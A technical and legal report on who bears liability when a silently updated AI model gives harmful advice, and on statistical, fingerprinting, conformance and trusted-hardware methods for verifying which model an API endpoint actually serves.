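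The two cases are compatible, since a vendor can be liable for its part in a decision without releasing the company that uses its software. But neither case extends liability to a model's developer. Workday supplied software designed for hiring, and the Canadian tribunal did not have to decide whether a supplier had caused the chatbot's mistake. A developer whose general-purpose model is used in a recruitment tool could plausibly argue that no employer had delegated anything to it.

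The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer.

### What a developer's contract promises

Contracts between companies can shift much of the cost of a failure. Anthropic's commercial terms in force in mid-2025 offered the service "as is", without a warranty that answers would be accurate. The customer had to judge whether the answers suited its use, including whether a person should review them, and had to warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

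Anthropic promised to defend customers against claims that their authorised use of the service infringed intellectual property, but made no similar promise about injuries caused by bad advice. Customers had to defend Anthropic against some claims, including those arising from uses that broke its policies. Those policies required a qualified professional to review medical or legal advice before it reached consumers.

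The terms also generally capped each side's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. A shop that spent £500 a month could therefore recover at most £6,000 from Anthropic, however large its losses. Such limits are understandable for a developer with many thousands of customers, because one bad update could affect all of them at once. But they may leave a deployer bearing most of the cost of a fault it could not see or prevent.

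### Dangerous advice after a silent update

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on a model it rents from a cloud company, and requests the model by a name that always points to the latest version. For months the chatbot refers any question about combining medicines to a pharmacist. Then the developer updates the model, the cloud company starts serving the new version, and neither tells the pharmacy. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for back pain. The chatbot says yes, and the customer is hospitalised with internal bleeding.

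BSA argues that duties should follow each company's role, because a company can only manage risks that it knows about and controls. It compares this to privacy law, which separates companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it on their behalf. Here, the developer would have to test the new version for general medical safety, and the pharmacy would have to check the finished chatbot and arrange human oversight. This division of work is sensible, but it doesn't include a trigger for the pharmacy to check again. BSA's scheme also has no role for the cloud company that switched the versions, so that company has no obvious duty. All three companies might do everything required of them and the customer could still get the wrong answer.

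The case for putting more responsibility on developers is that deployers cannot see what happens upstream. The developer knew about the update and could have announced it or kept the old version available, which would have been a small burden compared with the harm. Requiring disclosure may not be enough, though. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act's disclosure-based duties for providers do not solve the problem of responsibility being split among many companies, and that AI agents make existing information gaps worse.

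But the developer may know nothing about the pharmacy. Perhaps the pharmacy's system prompt asks for short, confident answers, and the new model follows that instruction more closely than the old one did. The developer's tests could have shown that the new model followed instructions better and was no less accurate on medical questions. If developers had to pay for the harm from every such combination, they might forbid all medical uses, including ones that help patients.

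Others would put more responsibility on deployers because deployers know how the model is being used. BSA itself considers the deployer generally best placed to review outputs, receive complaints and judge whether a use matches the intended one. The pharmacy chose to let a chatbot discuss medicines. It could have used ordinary software, which a model update would not affect, to send every question about drug combinations to a pharmacist. It could also have tested the chatbot every morning with a fixed set of dangerous questions. These precautions are easy enough that the silent update does not completely excuse the pharmacy. However, they would catch only the dangers it had thought of, and a small pharmacy might not know that the model behind a familiar name can change.

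The best allocation of responsibility here would combine parts of all three positions. Whoever changes the model, or switches customers to a new version, should have to give customers notice and time to test. The deployer should have to rerun its tests after a notice, and handle dangerous questions with safeguards that do not depend on the model. The injured customer should not have to work out which company failed before getting any compensation.

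Existing law provides only some of this. The chatbot is probably not high-risk under the AI Act unless the pharmacy intends it as a medical device, so Article 25 would not help even after the delay. Article 53 requires up-to-date documentation but does not clearly require a warning that the model has become more willing to discuss medicines. In Canada, the reasoning in *Moffatt* suggests that the pharmacy would be responsible. The agency theory in *Mobley* would apply to the developer only if the pharmacy had delegated a legally relevant function to it. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, much would depend on whether giving bad advice counts as an action.

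The Product Liability Directive comes closest to an answer for the customer, who could claim the full amount from the pharmacy as manufacturer of the chatbot, or from the developer if the model itself was defective. The pharmacy could then try to recover the developer's share, subject to their contracts. It would have to show that the model had changed and that the change caused the bad answer. If it kept only the chatbot's conversations and the model's name, it would have little evidence, because the update did not change the name.

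## Can an outsider tell which model an API is serving?

A customer like the pharmacy can gather its own evidence by sending prompts to the endpoint and comparing the answers with those of a *reference model*, a trusted copy of the named model. If the developer has released the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run one. The best current tests can often detect a different model even if it answers only one request in ten. They are much less reliable when the substitute is an earlier release of the named model. For closed models, an outsider has to rely on other kinds of evidence.

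### The statistical problem

Because sampling is random at any temperature above zero, a single mismatch proves nothing, and the auditor has to compare the two distributions of answers. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the endpoint. The *null hypothesis* is that the endpoint is honest, which in the simplest version means

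P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x and answer y.

The auditor sees only sampled answers, not these probabilities. Two samples will differ somewhat even when the null hypothesis is true. A test measures the difference as one number and flags the endpoint if that number is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

A test's *false-alarm rate* is how often it flags an honest endpoint, and its *power* is how often it flags one that is substituting another model. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 0.7, a test would flag about 5 of 100 honest endpoints and 70 of 100 substituting ones. Power can only be interpreted alongside the details it depends on, which are the substitute model, how many requests that model answers and how many prompts the auditor sends.

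### Names, writing style and benchmarks

The easiest check is to ask the model its name, but models often get this wrong. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. A dishonest API provider can also put the advertised model's name in a system prompt, and every substitute model Tian tested with such a prompt gave that name.

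Text classifiers, which learn to recognise models by their writing, do better at telling unrelated models apart. But they are right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when distinguishing a model from a quantised version of itself. Quantisation slightly shifts the probabilities of words the model would have used anyway, and this is nearly invisible in any one text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore does not use a classifier as its main point of comparison.

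An outsider can also compare benchmark scores, but a substitute can match the named model on one benchmark and fall far behind on another, as the shadow API sold as GPT-4o-mini did. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, add that benchmark audits typically use short questions and always take the most probable token. They can therefore miss differences in the longer, sampled answers that customers receive.

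### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues turned the problem into a *two-sample test*, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and the reference model, several times each, and measures how similar the answers are. The similarity k(y, y′) of two answers is simply the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), is

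MMD = (average k between reference answers) + (average k between endpoint answers) − 2 × (average k between a reference answer and an endpoint answer).

The test compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for a four-word description of a sofa, and each word counts as one token. The reference model answers "soft grey fabric sofa" and "soft grey velvet sofa", which match in three positions. The endpoint answers "large modern leather couch" and "large comfortable leather couch", which also match in three. No reference answer matches an endpoint answer in any position, so the MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 0 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the average match between them would also be around three, and the MMD would be near zero.

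To check whether an MMD is unusually large, the auditor can use a *permutation test*. The auditor pools all the answers, then randomly relabels them as "reference" or "endpoint" and recalculates the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If the endpoint is serving the reference model, the labels are arbitrary, and the original MMD should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original. Flagging the endpoint only when the p-value is below 0.05 keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%. Four answers allow too few different shuffles to reach any conclusion, so a real audit needs many more.

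In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten continuations per passage from each of the two models being compared. Their test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five open models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that makes a model's text traceable.) It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected swaps between different models every time, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

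They then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine API providers in summer 2024, all selling Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11 because their outputs differed from those of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One flagged endpoint, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B, differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo does. Perplexity may not have replaced the model, because its answers were less varied than the reference model's, and a different sampling setting could cause that. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers did not share the work with any of the nine companies before publishing it.

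### The rank-based uniformity test

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt to the API repeatedly, which costs money and gives the provider a pattern to look for. The rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues sends each prompt to the API only once and instead has the reference model answer it 100 times on the auditor's own machine.

The test then scores every answer. For each token in an answer, the reference model ranks its whole vocabulary by probability, and the score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear. An answer containing only the model's first choices scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A four-token answer with three first choices and one eighth choice scores (ln 8)/4, or about 0.52.

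Next, the auditor works out where the endpoint's answer to prompt i falls among the m reference answers:

r(i) = (number of reference answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / m,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 97 of the 100 reference answers, then r = 0.97. This is unremarkable for one prompt. But over 100 prompts, an honest endpoint's ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a substitute's ranks will tend to bunch up.

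The *Cramér–von Mises statistic* measures how far n ranks, sorted from lowest to highest, are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]².

Suppose two endpoints are each tested with four prompts. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for the first give ω² = 0.02, and ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for the second give ω² = 0.61. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 0.46, so the test would flag only the second endpoint.

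Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with a limit of 100 requests, averaging statistical power over substitution rates from 0 to 100%. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, average power was 0.39 to 0.64 for the rank-based test and 0.21 to 0.63 for Model Equality Testing. Both did poorly against 8-bit versions, with average power below 0.1 for two of the three models. The rank-based test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt designed to jailbreak the model, with average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

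An audit of live endpoints exposed a weakness in comparing answers position by position. Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral-7B always left out the space at the start of an answer, which shifted every later character by one place. Model Equality Testing, which compares answers this way, flagged the endpoint every time, but only 21% of the time after the researchers restored the space. The rank-based test flagged the endpoint 19% of the time even with the space missing.

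### Honest endpoints differ too

The rank-based test also flags endpoints whose temperature or *top-p* (a setting that excludes the least probable tokens) differs from the reference model's. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one if the API provider promised to apply the customer's settings. But many providers have undocumented settings. They may penalise repetition, add a default system prompt or run the model at 8-bit precision while still serving the model they advertise.

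The null hypothesis is then *composite*, because it has to cover the many distributions that an honest provider could produce. The hypothesis is that the named model produces the endpoint's answers under some configuration c in C, where C is the set of configurations that the auditor accepts as legitimate.

Gao and colleagues had already used a composite null hypothesis with two members, 32-bit and 16-bit weights, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both. They acknowledged that this could reduce the test's power. Accepting more configurations makes the problem worse, because the threshold has to be high enough for the most unusual honest one. For example, suppose 95% of honest audits score below 2 under the reference settings and below 9 with a repetition penalty. An auditor who raises the threshold from 2 to 9 to avoid accusing honest providers that penalise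 repetition will no longer catch a substitute model that scores 6.

Choosing C partly means deciding what customers are entitled to. A deployer that pays extra for 16-bit weights would want to exclude 4-bit versions from C, while one that cares only about getting the right model could include them.

### API-TAIL

In October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm Technologies published *API-TAIL*, a test for this composite problem. They observe that honest differences in settings tend to shift all of an endpoint's answers together, while a substitute model that handles only some of the requests gives answers that stand out individually. API-TAIL tries to remove the shared shift and then counts the answers that still look strange.

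It starts by measuring how surprising each answer is to the reference model. The *surprisal* of a token is s = −ln p, where p is the probability the reference model gave it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. At each position the model also has an expected surprisal H and a variance σ², which the auditor can calculate from the probabilities of all the possible tokens. At temperature T, the standardised score of an answer is

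z(T) = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ σ²),

with both sums running over the answer's tokens. A score near zero means that the answer is about as surprising as the model's own answers usually are, and a score of 3 means that it is three standard deviations more surprising.

For example, suppose an answer has 25 tokens, and at each position the reference model has only two candidates, with probabilities of 73% and 27%, as in the temperature example at the start of this report. An answer sampled from the reference model would contain about 6.7 of the less likely tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the endpoint's answer contains 16, then z = (16 − 6.7)/2.2, or about 4.2.

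The same answer would be less surprising from an endpoint running at a higher temperature. At T = 1.8, the answer's score falls to 2.9. API-TAIL therefore estimates the endpoint's temperature from its answers. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the answers' scores closest to zero. This estimated temperature also compensates for much of the effect of other settings.

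The test then counts the answers that score above 3 at that temperature. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the named model locally under every configuration in C, simulates many honest audits for each, and finds the count that 95% of those audits do not exceed. The auditor uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. The false-alarm rate is then at most about 5% for any configuration in C, but it can be higher for an endpoint whose settings the auditor did not anticipate.

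Mei and colleagues tested API-TAIL on 26 honest endpoints that served either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it through OpenRouter. One kind of request limited answers to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and the other allowed up to 400 tokens with the API provider's default settings. With 200 requests per audit, no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 0.069.

To measure power, they mixed real answers from other models' endpoints with answers they generated locally from the named model. If the substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, power was as follows:

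| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside API provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
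| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. In the worst case the test never detected it, and even with 400 requests and a substitution rate of 25%, power was only 0.07. The same release from an outside API provider was much easier to detect in longer answers. When the researchers fixed the sampling settings, as they did for short answers, the developer's version and the outside provider's version gave similar results. The developer's default settings therefore probably made its version harder to detect, and a dishonest API provider might be able to copy those settings.

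Qwen3.6-27B is about the same size as Qwen3.8-27B, so a provider would save little on computing by substituting the older model. A provider might still serve it by accident, for example by failing to update some servers. A deployer that tested its product only on the new release would want to know, but API-TAIL might not detect the substitution.

Mei and colleagues also left ten endpoints out of the false-alarm results and analysed them separately, because these endpoints used 4-bit weights, ignored the requested temperature or openly added a system prompt. API-TAIL flagged one Qwen endpoint with its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. One of the 4-bit Gemma endpoints also added a system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 53% of audits with longer answers. An honest provider that customises the model can therefore fail this test.

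Even among the other 26, the low false-alarm rates depend on the choice of C. When the researchers removed configurations with repetition penalties and the similar presence penalties, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 0.035 to 0.269. They had included such penalties partly because they had found in an earlier study that this developer uses one.

With the same composite null hypothesis, both older tests had a power of 0.00 against 10% substitution. This comparison is less certain than API-TAIL's own results, because the company that developed API-TAIL also adapted the older tests. For example, it gave Model Equality Testing two answers per prompt from each side instead of the usual ten or so. A separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt also gave 0.00, which makes it less likely that the adaptation caused the result. But neither older test was designed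 to handle so many configurations, and both may still be useful when the auditor knows exactly how the endpoint should be set up. No independent team has yet established how the three tests compare.

### One audit of 200 requests

Suppose the furniture shop rents Qwen3.8-27B from an API provider and hires an auditor to check that it is getting that model. The auditor downloads the weights and runs them under 19 configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, precisions and so on. After simulating 2,000 honest audits for each configuration, the auditor finds that the highest threshold is 5. (These are the number of configurations and the threshold that Mei and colleagues used for this model with longer answers.)

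The auditor then sends 200 ordinary prompts to the endpoint, once each, and saves the answers. This costs less than $0.16 in API charges. Scoring the answers with the local model takes about eight minutes on one GPU. The scores balance at a temperature of 0.87, where 11 of the 200 answers score above 3. Since 11 is more than 5, the test flags the endpoint.

This result would fit a substitution rate of 10%, with about 20 answers coming from another model and roughly half of them standing out. If only four of the 20 had stood out, along with one unusual answer from the real model, the count would have been 5 and the endpoint would have passed.

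How much a flag should worry the shop also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints substitute Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider for 10% of requests. With a power of 0.69, the test would catch about 35 of them. If it also flagged 5% of the other 950, it would raise about 48 false alarms, and most of the flagged endpoints would not be substituting. But on the 17 ordinary Qwen endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate for longer answers was 0.2%, which would mean about two false alarms among the 950. A flag is therefore strong evidence against a provider that resembles those 17, but much weaker evidence against one with unusual settings.

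The auditor could repeat the test with new prompts to rule out bad luck, but an honest provider with an unusual setting would produce the same result again. It would be more useful to ask the API provider for its system prompt and sampling settings, add them to C and recalculate the threshold. If 11 answers are still too many, the provider still needs to explain the result.

### Evidence for closed models

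API-TAIL and the rank-based test both need the model's weights, so an outsider cannot use them on Claude or GPT. One alternative is to use the developer's official API as the reference, as Zhang and colleagues did when they ran Model Equality Testing on shadow APIs. They caution that passing the test does not guarantee that an endpoint is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

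This approach can fail in long conversations. A reseller could send the first four turns to the real model and the rest to a cheaper one. Later turns cost the most because each request includes the whole conversation so far. Tian calculates that switching after turn four of eight would cut the reseller's bill by 52 to 61%. The substitute also tends to imitate the style of the earlier answers. When Claude Haiku took over from Claude Sonnet in this way, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54%.

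Long conversations also change a model's answers, so a test can flag an API that is serving the model it claims to serve. Tian asked Gemma for a random digit, and it answered 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. When the reference answers came from new conversations and the endpoint's answers came from long ones, Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged each of nine models at least 55% of the time.

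Tian's solution, LINEUP, gives the official API the same conversation as the reseller. At each of four turns, the auditor collects four official replies and ranks the reseller's reply among them. In tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, this flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and 81% of sessions with a substituted model, and one audit of Sonnet cost about $0.45. The auditor has to collect both sets of replies at about the same time. In an earlier run with a gap of two to four days, the test flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. LINEUP also requires access to the official API, and many customers use shadow APIs because they lack that access.

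Fingerprints offer another kind of evidence. IRIS, a method that Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) describe in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asks for random numbers and strings, because models have characteristic biases when they try to be random. It can also estimate what share of requests a known substitute is answering. If a fraction α of the real model's answers look atypical, a fraction q of the substitute's and a fraction f of the endpoint's, the estimated share is

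(f − α) / (q − α).

If α = 2%, q = 62% and f = 20%, for example, the substitute answers about 30% of requests. At that share, IRIS had an average power of 0.85 on pairs of models that differed enough for the test to work. But it also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of endpoints that served the same model through different API providers, because of differences in quantisation and low-level software. A mismatch therefore may not mean that a provider is serving the wrong model.

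Some closed models also return summaries of their reasoning, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using these summaries as evidence of which model is running.

### Changes over time

An auditor without a reference model can still check whether an endpoint has changed by comparing its current outputs with earlier ones. Some APIs return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token. The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they compare the averages from two periods and use a permutation test to judge whether the difference is too large to be chance. In laboratory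 tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

They monitored 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. When they asked some API providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

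In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in a model by using prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, the endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so one of the two tokens disappears from the answers. The researchers followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight.

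One of the eight matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The company had started redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A deployer that did not read the changelog could have missed the change.

Both methods detect changes but do not identify the model. An API provider that has served the wrong model since monitoring began would look stable, and a harmless software update can look like a substitution. However, the methods are cheap enough to run all the time, and a deployer could use an alert as a reason to rerun its own tests.

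### Providers that recognise a test

A dishonest API provider can defeat many of these methods if it recognises the auditor's requests and sends them to the real model. These requests can be easy to spot, because few customers ask an API to flip a coin repeatedly or send it only the letter "x". Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of test questions of several common kinds, while mistaking only 1% of real users' requests for tests.

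An API provider can also block a test without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. The minimum ruled out the one-token requests that log-probability tracking relies on.

The rank-based test, API-TAIL and LINEUP are harder for a provider to recognise because they use ordinary prompts or conversations. But the provider might still recognise the auditor's account or network address, so the auditor should use an account that looks like any other customer's or, better, have a real customer send the prompts.

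A provider that knows how the test scores answers can also try to evade it by generating several answers with the cheap model and returning the one that looks most like the real model's. In Tian's experiments with open models, choosing the best of eight answers reduced LINEUP's detection rate from 90% to 78%. But generating eight answers makes the substitute's output cost eight times as much, which removes much of the reason to cheat. Auditors can make this evasion harder by keeping the scoring method private or using several methods. To rule it out entirely, they would need the provider's cooperation, for example through trusted hardware that can prove which model it ran.

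## What can be verified when the developer or API provider cooperates?

Besides answering an auditor's prompts, an API provider that wants to show it is serving the right model can run a test suite that the developer wrote, generate answers in a way that the auditor can recompute, use hardware that certifies which software is running, or attach a cryptographic proof to an answer. The last two methods can convince even a customer who has never had access to the weights.

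### Conformance suites

A *conformance suite* is a fixed set of tests of whether one implementation behaves like another. Moonshot AI found large differences between its own API and other companies' on one benchmark, and published the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside its model Kimi K2.6. The "vendors" are the other companies that serve Kimi models. The suite has six checks:

| Check | What the vendor's endpoint has to do | Fault it should expose |
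|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Enforce the permitted values of settings such as temperature | Wrong or ignored settings |
| OCRBench | Read text in images | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Faulty preparation of images |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition maths problems with very long answers | Cache bugs and damage from quantisation |
| K2VV ToolCall | Call tools at the right time and in the right format | Tool errors, which compound in agents |
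| SWE-Bench | Fix software as an agent | Failures over a whole multi-step task |

A vendor has to pass pre-verification before starting the benchmarks. The cache mentioned in the AIME row stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so short answers may not reveal an error in it. Moonshot allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer on AIME.

The full suite took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours, while OCRBench alone takes five minutes. A company that already serves the model can run the full suite before a launch, but probably not after every software update.

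For the tool-call test, the vendor's endpoint receives conversations that Moonshot's own API has already answered. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the manual page for a version with 2,000 conversations, explains that the main score measures agreement on when to call a tool. It is an F1 score, which here means

F1 = 2 × (conversations where both called a tool) / (vendor's calls + Moonshot's calls).

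Suppose Moonshot's API calls a tool in five of ten conversations, and the vendor's endpoint does so in four, three of which are among Moonshot's five. Then F1 = 2 × 3/(5 + 4) = 0.67. EvalScope gives 0.73 as a rough pass mark, so this vendor would fail. A vendor can't be expected to score 1, because even Moonshot's API would not make every decision the same way twice. The faulty vLLM set-up, which made 248 tool calls where Moonshot's API made 1,286, could not have scored above 0.32.

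Another check tests whether each call fits the tool's declared format. Neither check compares the contents of the call with those of Moonshot's call. If a customer asks about order 4417 and the model looks up order 4471, the call passes both checks.

Early results varied widely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some vendors of Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference in their tool calling in 2025. When Moonshot announced the six-part suite, it gave scores only for its own API and promised a public leaderboard of vendors.

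Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the vendors it grades. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), a newsletter about an earlier version of the test, cites an outside evaluation to promote Moonshot's API as much better at tool calls. Vendors can at least check most of the grading, since Moonshot released everything except the SWE-Bench part. But the tool-call score treats Moonshot's decisions as correct by definition. If Moonshot's API had a bug, a vendor without the bug would lose marks.

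A grader that does not sell the model avoids this conflict. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, a Chinese-language page from a benchmarking company, covers 11 API providers for the later model Kimi K3. Its accuracy index gives an endpoint's results on three benchmarks as a percentage of a reference endpoint's results, with a 95% confidence interval to show how much of the difference could be due to chance.

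A conformance suite is most useful to vendors who want to find their own mistakes, because a dishonest vendor can easily recognise a public test.

### Recomputing the answers

An auditor who has the weights could try to run the same prompt on their own copy of the model and through the API, then compare the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with 100 prompts and two small open models, always taking the most probable token. The answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched the ones they generated themselves.

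Rounding is one reason the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its type, its software and how many other requests it is processing. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers.

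DiFR (divergence from reference) checks each token separately. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's complete answer into a reference copy of the model, which computes the scores for every position in one pass. The scores at each position are based on the preceding text the provider returned, so an early mismatch does not invalidate later comparisons. Processing existing text is often three to five times faster than generating it.

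Random sampling requires one more piece of cooperation. Many serving programs, including vLLM, add random noise g(i) to each token's score z(i) and pick the token with the highest total,

z(i) + T × g(i),

where T is the temperature. With noise from a suitable distribution, this gives each token the same chance as the sampling formula at the start of this report. A number called the *seed* determines all the noise. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise.

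For example, suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 at T = 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.1 and 1.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so the provider's software picks the second token. The verifier's hardware rounds differently and computes scores of 2.02 and 0.99. With the same noise, its totals are 2.12 and 2.49, so it also picks the second token. If the provider had returned the first token, the verifier would have recorded a gap of 0.37. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

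Another version of DiFR compares *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token. Modern models have at least 4,096 of these per token at a given layer, too many to send with every answer. The provider and the verifier each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which compresses them to, for example, eight numbers while roughly preserving distances. The provider sends the result as a fingerprint, and the verifier measures its distance from their own. Activations can differ even when the chosen token is the same, so this version needs far less text to detect a difference.

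The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest to verify of the three models in the study. Each score is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered set-up looks more suspicious than a batch from the unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

| Change by the provider | Tokens alone | Activation fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.999 with 300 tokens | 0.9997 with 2 tokens |
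| Cache at 8 bits | 0.998 with 3,000 tokens | 0.998 with 8 tokens |
| Different seed | 0.9999 with 100 tokens | Does not check sampling |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.77 with 10,000 tokens | Does not check sampling |

The temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from several hardware set-ups, which made them vary more. When the provider and the verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Averaging can also hide rare faults. In one simulated bug, the software picked at random between the two highest-scoring candidates for 1% of tokens. Averaging did not reveal this, but a score based only on the most extreme gaps detected it with 10,000 tokens.

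Fingerprints of a model's activations cannot verify how text was sampled, because a provider could write any text and then run the real model over it to get the right activations. The provider would still have to run the real model, so it would save little money by cheating.

On this model, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's software changed the results about as much as switching to an 8-bit cache did, so the researchers left Hugging Face's software out of the honest baseline. A provider using that software with the correct weights could therefore fail the test.

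Karvonen and colleagues tried the token version on five commercial endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the seed unnecessary. Groq's results were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, as each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

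A dishonest provider could pass such a test by using the real model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the seed, the sampling code and the full text the model received, including any hidden prompt. It also needs the weights, so customers of a closed model have to trust the developer or an auditor to check for them. For Anthropic to check Claude on Bedrock, AWS would have to give it the conversations.

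Even open-weight models can be expensive to run. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that the smallest official set-up for Kimi K2 at 8-bit precision and a context of 128,000 tokens requires 16 GPUs. The verifier can cut costs by checking a random sample of answers, which is enough to find a fault that affects many of them.

### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator should not be able to read or change. The hardware computes a *hash* of the software it loads. A hash is a short value that changes if the data changes. The hardware then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer controls, producing a signed statement called an *attestation*. If the software also hashes the weights, a customer can compare both hashes with published values before sending a request. A smaller or quantised model would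 have a different hash.

As Cai and colleagues point out, the customer must know the correct hashes, which requires open serving software and a reliable way to publish model hashes. The customer's software must also check that its encrypted connection ends inside the attested machine. Otherwise, a router could present a valid attestation and send the request elsewhere.

TEEs now slow busy services only slightly. Cai and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and found that the TEE reduced output by 15% with one request at a time but by less than 3% with 64 at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found that the slowdown shrank on the newer H200 as batches and inputs grew. Moving data between the main processor and the GPU is an important source of the overhead, according to earlier work reviewed in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

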